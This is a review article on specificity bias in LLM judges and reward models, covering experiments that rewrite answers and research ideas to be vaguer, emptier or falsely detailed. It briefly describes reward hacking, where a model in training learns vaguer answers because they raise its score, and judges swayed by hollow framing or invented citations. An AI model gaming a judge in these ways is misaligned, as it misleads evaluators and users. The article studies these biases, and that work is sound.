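# Specificity bias in language-model judgements: when vague descriptions are rated above concrete ones

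## What it means to rate a vague description above a concrete one

Specificity bias is a tendency to rate a vague description above a concrete one of equal or greater worth. Researchers look for it in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people increasingly use them to grade answers, rank research ideas and decide what a summary keeps. Often the model sees only a description of the thing it evaluates, such as a plan for an experiment that nobody has run. If a broad, promising description scores higher than a precise one, writers gain by leaving out the details that would let others check their claims.

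Direct evidence for the bias is scarce and mixed. Few experiments vary specificity alone, and most of those used models that are now outdated. Some researchers have found the reverse, that models rate descriptions with specific detail higher even when the detail is false.

### How language models come to judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as combining the material under evaluation with a context, usually a set of instructions, and taking the verdict from what the model generates next. A scoring prompt might supply a news article and a summary of it, and ask for marks from 1 to 5 on four qualities. A comparison prompt supplies the article with two summaries and asks which is better, sometimes allowing a tie. Other prompts ask a yes-or-no question,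 such as whether the article supports a given sentence. Earlier work cited in the survey found that model verdicts were closer to human ones when the model compared texts than when it scored them. The format may also affect how a judge rates vague descriptions, since a text scored on its own is not set beside a more concrete one.

Many researchers use the term only for models that grade the output of other models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) extends it to models that grade human writing, including research ideas and job applications. This wider sense fits the subject of this report better.

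A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number instead of text. They train it on preference data, which records which of two responses somebody chose, and then use its scores to train other models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for turning scores into preferences. If two responses to the same query score s₁ and s₂, the probability that the first is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The paper uses "preference model" for both reward models and LLM judges, since developers can use either to judge which of two responses is better.

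An LLM judge that overrates vague answers distorts a ranking. If a reward model has the same fault, the model being trained can learn to give vaguer answers because they raise its score, which is a form of reward hacking.

A model also makes judgements when it summarises, although it gives no score. In summarising a report of a drug trial, it may keep the fact that the drug lowered blood pressure and drop the dose, the patients' ages and the eight-week duration. It often states the remaining finding as a generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category. Such a choice is weaker evidence of a preference than a score, because the user asked for a short text and the model had to leave something out.

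### Two proposals

Suppose that a funder asks an LLM judge to choose between two invented proposals about reasoning errors in language models. Here is the framework proposal:

> We propose a unified framework for reliable reasoning in language models. It will combine insights from verification, cognitive science and human feedback to address the root causes of reasoning errors, and will open new directions for building trustworthy systems across many domains and applications.

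And here is the classifier proposal:

> We will train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to flag wrong steps in its arithmetic. On 1,300 school mathematics problems, we will compare the classifier with asking the model to check its own work, and we expect the classifier's detection rate to be 15 percentage points higher.

Each description is 48 words long. A year later, a reader of the classifier proposal could check whether its authors trained the classifier, ran it on the 1,300 problems and compared it with self-checking, and whether the gap reached 15 points. The reader could also notice that the proposal doesn't mention false alarms, which matters because a classifier that flagged every step would have a perfect detection rate.

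The framework proposal makes almost no specific commitments. It does not name the insights or the root causes, and a diagram in a blog post would fulfil its promise about as well as a working system would. Even an omission is hard to spot, because the proposal gives readers too little detail to expect anything else in particular.

Either project might still deserve the money. The classifier might be a dull idea that three other groups have already tried, and whoever wrote the framework proposal might have an excellent plan that they left out of it.

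### What vagueness is not

Specificity is how far a description narrows down what somebody claims or proposes, so that a reader could tell whether it is true or whether anyone carried it out. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, give the idea a formal basis borrowed from semantics: the fewer possible situations a description fits, the more specific it is. "Small red chair" fits fewer than "red chair". Vagueness is the lack of specificity. In *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted language in journalism, it covers phrasing so broad that it could mean anything, which is hard to refute because it leaves no clear "point of attack". (Philosophers often use "vague" more narrowly, for words with fuzzy boundaries such as "tall".)

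Generality is different from vagueness, though "broad" can mean either. "The square of every odd number is odd" is general because it covers infinitely many cases, but it is also about as precise as a claim can be, since a single counterexample would disprove it. *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, by Huang, Chang and colleagues, gives the example "Paris is located on the earth", which is vague because it is true but tells the reader almost nothing.

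A claim that rules out little can still be the right one to make. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who has to say where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born. The specific answer is Victoria, but a speaker who does not know that can truthfully say "Australia". The paper tested language models from the older Pythia family, which seldom fell back on a broader answer like this. They mostly gave specific answers, even about people whose names the researchers had invented. This finding is about what models write and does not show how they judge descriptions.

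A hedged claim can still be specific, because hedging concerns confidence and specificity concerns content. For example, "There is a 70% chance that the detection rate will rise by 15 points" is both hedged and specific, while "this will certainly transform the field" is neither. Experiments need to separate the two because a judge may react to tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that "the answer is definitely X" may outscore "likely X, though Y is also possible" even when the uncertain answer is more accurate.

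A short text can be more concrete than a long one, even though it has less room for detail. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives an example from network maintenance, in which a judge might favour a long, vague troubleshooting guide over one short command that fixes the fault.

A plainly worded description is not necessarily vague. Bharadwaj and colleagues contrast a simple sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure with a technical version about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The technical version sounds more exact, but it adds almost nothing that a reader could check.

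### Measuring specificity

The obvious way to measure specificity is to ask people to rate a text on a scale or choose between two texts. Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use an LLM instead and check a sample by hand. When Srinivas and colleagues did this, the LLM's labels matched those of human annotators 94.1% of the time on whether a completed sentence fitted the known facts, but only 87.4% of the time on whether it was specific. LLM ratings can also change when a text gains no useful information. In *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026), a project on automated coaching, adding the empty remark "This was observed during practice" raised the average specificity score slightly, from 2.95 to 3.00. A bigger worry is that the method is circular, since if LLMs misjudge vague text, they are poorly suited to measuring how vague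 a text is.

Counting checkable claims makes the measurement less subjective. The classifier proposal contains at least four, while the framework proposal contains at most one, that a framework will exist. However, a count gives trivial and false claims the same weight as important true ones.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, measure specificity by structure instead. They treat an argument as a tree, with the thesis at the root and supporting points branching from it. Their measure is the longest path from the thesis to a final point, as assessed by GPT-4o. Two answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote about the benefits of exercise illustrate this. In the vague answer, exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being, which gives four branches of one step each. In the concrete answer, exercise reduces visceral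 fat, which in turn lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, so one branch is two steps deep. Because the measure depends on the length of the chain, a long chain of vague reasons would presumably also score well.

Another approach, from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), treats a rule as ambiguous to the extent that people would disagree about which concrete actions comply with it. The same test would work on proposals. Readers would see several possible outcomes and say which of them would fulfil the plan, and the measure would be how much they disagree. They would probably disagree a great deal about the framework proposal.

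### Length and specificity in image descriptions

Length complicates most of these measures because longer texts tend to contain more detail. Kapur and colleagues built a dataset to separate length from detail. They took 5,000 photographs from a public collection, each with five human-written captions, and had GPT-4o-mini lengthen the captions in two ways. A "verbose" description restated one caption in more words, and a "composite" description merged the content of all five. For a photograph of three girls playing a video game, the verbose version begins "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls". The composite adds that the girls are young, sit next to each other and are playing on a Nintendo Wii with wheels.

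To measure specificity, the researchers used a program that estimates how well a caption fits an image. They scored each caption against all 5,000 photographs and recorded the rank of its own photograph. A rank of first means that the caption fits its own photograph better than any of the others. On average, the correct photograph ranked 12th for the composite descriptions, 27th for the original captions and 34th for the verbose ones. The composites still did better when the researchers controlled for length.

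Thirty people then each looked at 30 images, with two descriptions per image, and chose the description they would want if they could not see the image. They preferred the composite description to the verbose one, which was matched for length (p < 0.001), and to the short original (p = 0.01). Neither word frequency nor reading difficulty explained their choices. In a separate experiment, people also judged the composite description to be more specific.

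This result calls for some caution. The instructions told participants to take into account that a long description may contain less information than a short one. The verbose captions are also stilted, so some of the preference may be a dislike of padding. Finally, all the participants were human, so the result gives a human baseline, at least for true details about a visible scene. Model judges could differ from it in either direction.

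When told to be as concise as possible, GPT-4o-mini wrote slightly more specific captions than it did without a length limit. Captions written under a hard cap of 200 characters were less specific than the concise ones at matched lengths.

### One phrase, two opposite meanings

In this report, "specificity bias" means favouring the vague text over the concrete one, but some researchers use the term for the opposite tendency. *BiasScope* (2026), which presents an automated method for discovering biases in LLM judges, defines it as preferring specific and detailed information over general information, even where the general information is more relevant. The judge in that case was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. This report calls the opposite tendency "concreteness bias", the term *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses for a preference for answers with details such as numbers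 and complex terminology.

### What would show the bias

A judge that picks the framework proposal over the classifier proposal has not yet shown a bias. The two differ in ambition and in subject, and a funder could reasonably prefer the larger problem. A fair test needs one idea at two levels of specificity, for instance the classifier proposal against this version of it:

> We will use a language model's rich internal signals to help detect many of its reasoning mistakes. We will compare this approach with an established alternative on a suitable set of benchmark problems, and we expect it to perform substantially better.

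Bharadwaj and colleagues use the term "counterfactual pair" for two versions of a text that differ mainly in a single feature. They argue that correlations in ordinary text cannot show which feature influenced the judge, because several features may vary together.

Even a careful rewrite changes more than specificity. The vague version above also has 48 words, but only because filler ("rich", "help", "many of the") replaced the missing details. Without the filler it would be shorter, and length alone can sway judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the judges favoured padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on its measure, while Claude slightly favoured shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o showed almost no preference (−0.04). An experimenter therefore has to choose between a difference in length and a difference in padding, and ideally tests both. Order, tone and formatting also need to be controlled.

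The worth of a description must also be judged independently of the model under test, by a panel of experts, a majority of human readers, or later events. *BiasScope* starts from pairs in which one answer is already known to be better. A model rewrites the worse answer to add the suspect feature, and if the judge then makes more mistakes than before, the feature counts as a bias. This method suits vagueness because removing correct and relevant details will rarely improve a description. It fails where the details are wrong, as when a birthplace is stated confidently but incorrectly, because the vaguer text is then better.

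Bharadwaj and colleagues report two numbers for such tests. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature amplified, here the vaguer one. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model's preference differs from that of the human majority. Neither is enough alone. Suppose a model prefers the vague version in 70 of 100 pairs and people do so in 50. The 20-point gap shows the direction of the error, but the number of disagreements could be anywhere from 20 to 80, depending on which pairs each side chose. A high miscalibration rate doesn't show the direction, since a judge that overrates detail could also produce one. Skew also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

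A result for one judge may not hold for another. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) covers 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, which were 96.5% accurate on average at classifying answers. On ambiguous items, however, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. A choice between two descriptions of nearly equal worth is ambiguous almost by definition, so high overall accuracy gives little assurance about how a judge will handle it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly cautions that a judge's overall agreement with human preferences can hide its individual quirks.

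## Experiments that rewrite the same text to be vaguer or emptier

Two studies have tested judges on many pairs of texts, using a language model to make one text in each pair vaguer or emptier. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to research questions to be broader but less detailed. Four reward models preferred the vaguer answers about 61% of the time, far more often than expert readers did. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote research ideas in various ways, some of which removed the substance and kept the promotional language. Of their six LLM judges, one almost always scored the substantive version higher and another almost never did.

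### Why the researchers rewrote each answer twice

Researchers can make a counterfactual pair by asking a language model for a vaguer version of an answer, but the model usually makes other changes too, such as correcting typos, tidying the formatting or shifting the tone. A difference in the judge's ratings may then be due to those changes rather than the vagueness.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with sentiment. They had a language model reverse the sentiment of responses from a public dataset and then reverse it back, and scored the results with a reward model. The whole distribution of scores shifted from that of the original responses, which implies that the rewrites had changed more than sentiment.

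Their solution is to rewrite twice and leave the original out of the comparison. For vagueness, this works as follows:

1. A model answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to be vaguer.
3. It rewrites the vague version to be concrete again.
4. The judge compares the texts from steps 2 and 3.

When a vague rewrite is compared with a second rewrite that makes it concrete again, the rewriter has written both texts. If the rewriter always fixes typos, neither text has any, and the effect of fixing them cancels out. Let R be the reward score, y the original answer, V a rewrite towards vagueness and C a rewrite towards concreteness. The estimated effect of vagueness on one answer is then R(V(y)) − R(C(V(y))). With a single rewrite, the estimate would be R(V(y)) − R(y).

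Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is an unbiased estimate under two conditions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the rewriter must fix typos as often when making a text vague as when making it concrete. Second, the side effects must change the score by the same amount whether the text is vague or concrete.

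Rewriting text to be vaguer could easily break the first condition. A model may add headings or a more upbeat tone when it makes text more general, but not when it makes text more precise. The proof also covers only the average difference in score, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues count how often the difference is positive. Side effects that cancel out in an average can still change which text wins a close comparison.

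### The vagueness test

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. People had written 78 of these for an earlier dataset, and the team generated the other 22 on similar topics. One question was how researchers have studied generating clarification questions. The team chose research questions because these need detailed answers, so a preference for vague ones would be a clear flaw.

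GPT-4o wrote all the texts. For the vague version, it was told to write an overview that sounds comprehensive, touches briefly on a wider range of aspects and seems "broad in scope rather than deep in explanation of any single point". For the concrete version, it was told to be more precise and explain the aspect most relevant to the question in more depth, at roughly the same length.

The four reward models were two sizes of Gemma 2 and two small Llama 3 models. All four were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, a collection known as Skywork, so their results are not independent. The three LLM judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each one read the question and both answers, then chose the first answer, the second or a tie. The judges were instructed to give their verdict before a brief justification.

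The formulas for the two measures are short. For pair i, let Δᵢ be the score of the vague version minus the score of the concrete one. Let I(Δᵢ > 0) equal 1 if the model prefers the vague version and 0 otherwise, and let Hᵢ equal 1 if most of the human readers prefer it and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs:

Skew = (1/N) Σ I(Δᵢ > 0)

Miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |I(Δᵢ > 0) − Hᵢ|

Suppose there are ten pairs. The model prefers the vague version in pairs 1 to 6, and the readers prefer it in pairs 6 and 7. The model's skew is 60% and the readers' is 20%. They disagree on pairs 1 to 5 and on pair 7, so the miscalibration rate is 60%.

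### What the models preferred

Averaged over the four reward models, the skew for vagueness was about 61% and the miscalibration rate was above 50%. Random guessing would produce a miscalibration rate of about 50%, so on these pairs the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which answer the experts would prefer.

With 100 pairs, the models' 61% preference for the vague version has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so the true rate could be close to an even split. The evidence of bias is the gap between the models and the human readers, who chose the vague version much less often. Length shows a similar pattern, with the reward models preferring the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and human readers in 33.7%.

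The LLM judges also tended to choose the vague answers, and did so more often than human readers. They differed most from the readers on length and vagueness. The paper shows the size of this effect only in a bar chart without printed values, so it is hard to compare the three judges precisely.

### Breadth, formatting and the human readers

The two versions differed in breadth as well as vagueness. The instructions asked for many aspects in the vague answer and only one in the concrete answer, so each pair compares a shallow survey with a closer look at a single point. Someone who asks how a field has studied a problem might reasonably want the survey. A model that picks the survey may be choosing it for its coverage, and might have rated a detailed survey even higher.

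Rewriting twice doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects only for changes that the rewriter makes in both directions. Here, one rewrite adds breadth and the other removes it.

The vague and concrete answers may also have differed in formatting. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer is a list of eight bullet points, from "Objective and Significance" to "Prospective Trajectories", while the concrete answer is in ordinary paragraphs. In a separate test of formatting, the same reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time. If many of the vague answers were lists, some of the 61% could reflect a preference for lists. However, human readers liked structure about as much in that test, and they still chose the paragraphs in the printed example.

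Another weakness is that three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs themselves. The questions needed specialist knowledge, which they had, but they also knew the hypothesis and could probably tell which answer was meant to be the vague one. For the other four features, the team recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for online studies.

The three experts had a weighted agreement rate of 85.7% on the 98 pairs that remained after the team set aside ties and three-way splits. This was the highest rate for any of the five features, but it works out to 56 unanimous decisions and 42 by two to one. One expert therefore dissented on more than two-fifths of the pairs, so for many questions the concrete answer can't have been obviously better.

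### Vagueness in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that reward models learn these preferences from flaws in their training data. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. For length, the figures were −0.09 and +0.67. The models seem to rely on features that people care little about or slightly dislike.

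To look for the source, the team took 2,500 of the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o label each response as vague or not:

| Which response was vague | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the rejected response | 45.8% |
| Only the chosen response | 2.1% |
| Both | 1.8% |
| Neither | 50.3% |

In pairs where only one response was vague, the vague response was rejected about 96% of the time. A model that learned from these pairs ought to avoid vague answers. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that vague statements go unpenalized in training data because they are harder to falsify.

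However, the labels may be unreliable. GPT-4o labelled whether each response "contains vagueness" using a prompt that didn't define the term and that revealed which response had been chosen and which had been rejected. Revealing this may have made GPT-4o more likely to label the rejected response as vague. Testing whether the training data discourages vagueness at all would require labels made without that information.

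Skywork also includes pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to correct several biases, among them a preference for concrete detail. Those pairs could have pushed the reward models towards vaguer text, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Retraining the reward models

The team then tried to remove the bias with further training. They selected Skywork pairs in which GPT-4o had labelled neither response as vague, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to be vague, leaving the chosen one unchanged. They trained the reward models on the 1,000 new pairs for three passes.

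The skew for vagueness fell by 29.8 percentage points, to about 31% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 16.5 to 43.2 points). The miscalibration rate fell by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0). Jargon was the only other feature with a clear fall in miscalibration. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training the models against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the skew for vagueness to 38.5%.

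These improvements are large, but GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, following the same instructions. The reward models may therefore have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague, perhaps by the long lists of aspects. Vague answers written by people or by a different model would be a harder test.

Similar retraining has worked for other biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for finding features that a reward model overvalues. The chosen response was again left unchanged, and GPT-4o added the suspect feature to the rejected one. Retraining on these pairs improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

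However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can strengthen another when a reward model relies on several misleading features that tend to occur together. If developers correct for one feature, a model in training can still raise its score through the others. For example, a reward model that has learned to penalise vagueness might begin to reward detail for its own sake. The vagueness test would probably miss this, because it had no pairs in which the concrete version was deliberately false.

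### Do newer models have the same bias?

Newer models have replaced all three LLM judges in this study, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the vagueness test on their successors. The closest evidence comes from *BiasScope*, whose automated search for biases also covered Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two of the biases it found were the opposite, favouring specificity. The model tended to favour answers that looked precise even when the precision was wrong, and it preferred specific, practical advice to general caution where caution might have been wiser.

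This search was open-ended and did not compare vague answers with concrete ones of the same length. Its results give reason to doubt that every judge favours vague text, but they are weak evidence about the successors of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Research ideas with the substance removed

Ji and colleagues tested judges on research ideas, which brings their study closer to the case of a funder choosing between proposals. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, is based on 600 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine learning conferences. Each idea comes in 15 versions, counting the original, with DeepSeek-V3 as the rewriter. These are the versions that matter most here:

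| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Plain Core | Removes the rhetoric and keeps the idea |
| Grand Narrative | Adds a broad, visionary framing and keeps the idea |
| Enriched | Adds substantive information |
| Hollow | Removes the substantive support and keeps the persuasive presentation |
| Flawed | Introduces weaknesses in the logic |
| Deceptive Hollow | Combines Hollow with a visionary framing and claims of novelty |
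| Confident Flaw | Combines Flawed with a very confident tone |

Hollow and Deceptive Hollow come closest to a vague description. Grand Narrative differs because it keeps the specific idea and adds rhetoric to it.

The judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity in three settings. In the first, they saw no background literature. In the second, they saw the titles and abstracts of a fixed set of papers from the field. In the third, they saw the titles and abstracts of 50 papers retrieved for the particular idea.

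Ji and colleagues report three measures:

- **Style Bias Index (SBI):** the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled version and the score of a simple paraphrase. The published formula also subtracts the Plain Core score from both, but the two subtractions cancel out. Lower is better.
- **Substance Recognition Rate (SRR):** the share of pairs in which the version with more substance gets the higher score. The pairs are Enriched against Plain Core, Plain Core against Hollow, and Plain Core against Flawed. Higher is better.
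- **Adversarial Win Rate (AWR):** the share of pairs in which a substantive idea in plain language scores higher than a weak idea in persuasive packaging. Higher is better.

With no background literature, the results were:

| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 0.478 | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
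| OpenReviewer | 0.494 | 16% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |

The judges' results vary widely, and model size doesn't explain the differences, since the smaller Qwen model did much better than the larger one. OpenReviewer is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on scientific reviewing, which apparently raised its adversarial win rate from 1% to 61%. None of the six judges comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so none of them was among the LLM judges in the vagueness test.

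Background literature did not reliably help. With papers retrieved for each idea, Llama-3.1-8B's adversarial win rate rose to 25%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 75% to 42%.

The results are also less precise than reported. The paper gives a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points for the 94% figure. But the printed errors for the two rates match p(1 − p)/100, which is the variance of a proportion p measured on 100 pairs. The standard error is the square root of that, or about 2.4 points for the 94% figure and 4.8 points for the 63% figure. The match also suggests that each rate is based on only about 100 pairs, although each setting has 9,000 texts.

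### Ties and the direction of the bias

The substantive version wins only if it scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. A low win rate can therefore reflect ties rather than a preference for empty text. A judge that gave every idea the same score, for example, would get 0% on both rates.

OpenReviewer came close to doing this. On the fixed set of papers, its style index fell to 0.078 and both its rates fell to zero. Ji and colleagues suggest its scores had collapsed towards a single value.

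Ties are a less convincing explanation for Llama-3.1-8B's 1% result. With no background literature, that model had the highest style index of the six, so its scores changed with the wording, and it may well have preferred the packaged ideas. Separate counts of ties and losses would settle this, but the published rates combine them.

The style index also fails to show the direction of a score change, so a judge that adds half a point to every Grand Narrative version gets the same index as one that deducts half a point. Random variation in the scores also raises the index. The effect was largest for clarity, at 1.185, followed by feasibility at 0.702. Clarity is partly a quality of the writing, so a judge that changes its clarity score after a rewrite may be scoring correctly.

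When the researchers ranked all 600 ideas, restyling changed 4.6% of the top-5 shortlist and 15.9% of the top-30 one, but these figures similarly don't show whether the grander versions moved up or down.

Comparing the other two measures gives a rough idea of the direction. If persuasive packaging fooled the judges, weak ideas should do better with it, and the adversarial win rate should be lower than the substance recognition rate. With no background literature, the adversarial win rate was higher for four of the six judges and one point lower for the other two. The comparison is imperfect because the substance recognition rate also includes the Enriched pairs, and because packaging can break ties that would otherwise count as failures. Still, it gives little sign that these judges generally reward a grand but empty pitch.

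It is also unclear how well the Hollow versions represent vagueness. Two people checked whether a sample of the rewrites preserved the original idea. For Grand Narrative, they found the substance intact in 90% of pairs and the quality unchanged in 87.5%. The published breakdown covers six kinds of rewrite, but not Hollow or Deceptive Hollow. Without such a check, it is hard to know how much detail DeepSeek-V3 removed, or whether it replaced the missing details with vague claims or just left them out.

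### Warning the judge about style

Ji and colleagues first tried telling the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring. The instruction made little difference on average across the four general-purpose judges and the three settings. The adversarial win rate rose from 55.4% to 57.1%, and the substance recognition rate from 50.4% to 55.1%, while the style index got slightly worse.

Those averages hide large changes in opposite directions. With no background literature, the instruction raised the adversarial win rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 63% to 85% and lowered that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 75% to 53%.

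A trained style detector worked better. This small language model reads an idea before the judge does and writes a note describing the type of style, how far it departs from a neutral presentation, and how the judge should allow for it. The judge then scores the idea with this note in its prompt. To train the detector, the researchers compared a judge that received its notes with one that received ideal notes, and adjusted the detector to make the two judges' outputs more alike.

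With the detector, the average adversarial win rate rose to 89.9% and the substance recognition rate to 75.9%, while the style index improved only slightly, from 0.566 to 0.501. When a strong language model without this training wrote the notes, the adversarial win rate rose to 85.3%, but the style index worsened to 0.999, which Ji and colleagues attribute to over-correction.

The largest change was in Llama-3.1-8B, whose adversarial win rate with no background literature went from 1% to 99%. A jump that large suggests the notes may come close to identifying which texts the judge should mark down. The detector's 2,000 training pairs probably came from the same recipes as the test texts, so it may have learned to recognise those recipes. Testing it on vague proposals from human applicants would show whether it can also detect vagueness that the recipes didn't produce.

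### Testing vagueness separately

Some biases are much easier to isolate than vagueness. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) covers seven biases, and it introduces four of them with a fixed template that leaves the answer itself unchanged. The other three required rewriting the answer, but human readers found no measurable change in quality. The researchers could therefore treat any change in the score as an error.

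When a rewrite makes a text vaguer, a lower score may be entirely correct, because the missing detail is part of what the judge ought to assess.

Breadth, at least, can be separated from vagueness. An experimenter could write four versions of each description, as with this sentence based on the earlier classifier proposal:

| | Concrete | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | We will test the classifier on 1,300 school mathematics problems. | We will test the classifier on suitable mathematics problems. |
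| **Broad** | We will test the classifier on 1,300 school mathematics problems, 400 logic puzzles and 200 programming tasks. | We will test the classifier on suitable problems in mathematics, logic and programming. |

Bharadwaj and colleagues in effect compared the narrow concrete version with the broad vague one. Comparing the two versions within each row would show the effect of vagueness with breadth held constant. The concrete versions are a little longer, so the experimenter would still have to control for length.

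When an applicant submits a vague proposal, the vagueness may be a sign that there is no plan behind it, so a judge has reason to mark it down. Even a well-controlled rewrite removes this connection, because the vague and concrete versions describe the same plan. A judge could therefore rate both versions equally in an experiment and still choose poorly among real applications.

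## Experiments in which judges prefer specific detail

In several experiments, judges showed the opposite of specificity bias, choosing a wrong answer over a right one because the wrong answer had more numbers, citations or facts. The effect was strong in GPT-3.5 and in some small models trained as judges, but several more capable models hardly showed it. Judges from 2026 even seem to rate an answer lower when a citation is added. The effect was largest in judges that compare answers about images.

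### Concreteness bias

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, count a preference for answers with citations of authorities, numbers or complex terminology as concreteness bias. They found the bias by running six judges on existing tests, looking for what the wrongly chosen answers had in common, and checking each guess on further examples.

The test set has 80 pairs of responses, 14 of which concern concreteness. In each of those 14, one response is right and the wrong one looks more concrete. Neither response is more than twice as long as the other, because length began to sway a judge beyond that ratio. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which gives 28 verdicts per judge on concreteness. Guessing would get 14 right on average.

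GPT-4o got 26 right, Llama 3 70B got 25 and GPT-3.5 got 17. Auto-J and the smaller Prometheus 2, both fine-tuned to act as judges, got 13 each. Two of the four reward models made no mistakes.

With so few pairs, a score of 13 is indistinguishable from guessing. The experiment also has no control version of each pair in which the wrong answer lacks the extra detail. A judge may therefore have failed because it didn't detect the error, whether or not it preferred the detail.

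*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* deals with both problems. Its concreteness test has 362 pairs, drawn from a dataset in which people had already chosen the better response. Gemini 2.0 Flash took concrete detail out of the better response and put some into the worse one, changing as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which it still agreed with the human choice. The measure covers only the pairs that a judge originally got right, and gives the share that it got wrong after the rewrite:

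| Judge | Kind | Right verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | General model | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | General model | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model | 45.5% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned judge | 30.7% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Fine-tuned judge | 68.6% |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned judge | 75.1% |
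| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% |

The filter probably makes the strong models look a little better than they are, since it removed any pair that Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged, but the differences are too large for the filter to have caused them. The paper suggests that general models have enough knowledge to recognise misleading detail, while fine-tuning may make smaller judges rely on superficial patterns.

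### What a low score leaves open

In both tests the right answer is always the less concrete one, so a judge that favoured vague answers would do well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.7% rules out a strong preference for added detail, but it is compatible with the preference for vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in the same model.

The same gap makes it hard to tell whether Park and colleagues' training data pushed the Skywork reward models towards preferring vague responses. The data consists of 8,504 pairs in which the rejected response is polished but wrong. For some pairs, GPT-4 wrote a question that resembled the original but differed in meaning, and answered it. The researchers used this answer as the rejected response and paired it with a weaker model's answer to the original question. The rejected response was therefore off topic, but usually more concrete.

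Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction. When they added their pairs to a reward model's training, its score on the concreteness test fell from 28 out of 28 to 26. This result is weak evidence about whether the model acquired an aversion to detail, because such an aversion could only have helped it on this test. Detecting the aversion would require pairs in which the concrete answer is right.

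### Citations that nobody can look up

A citation is a special kind of detail because it adds only a claim of support to an answer. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested whether invented citations sway judges. For each of 150 pairs of answers, they had a language model make up a book reference, a web address or a quotation for the worse answer. They then counted how often each judge's verdict stayed the same.

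GPT-4o kept its verdict in 78.7% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 66.2%. Judges also change some verdicts when an identical prompt is repeated. In that baseline, GPT-4o gave the same verdict 92.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 90.6%, so the effect was roughly 14 percentage points for GPT-4o and 24 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4-Turbo the difference was only one point. Web addresses had less influence than books or quotations.

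The count treats all changes alike, so a judge that switched away from the answer with the fake reference would also look less robust. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) addressed this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by rerunning the test with citations attached to the better answer as well as the worse one. Most of their results concern typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models marked the cited answer down. Their median accuracy was 66% without a citation, 81% when the worse answer had the citation, and 41% when the better answer had it.

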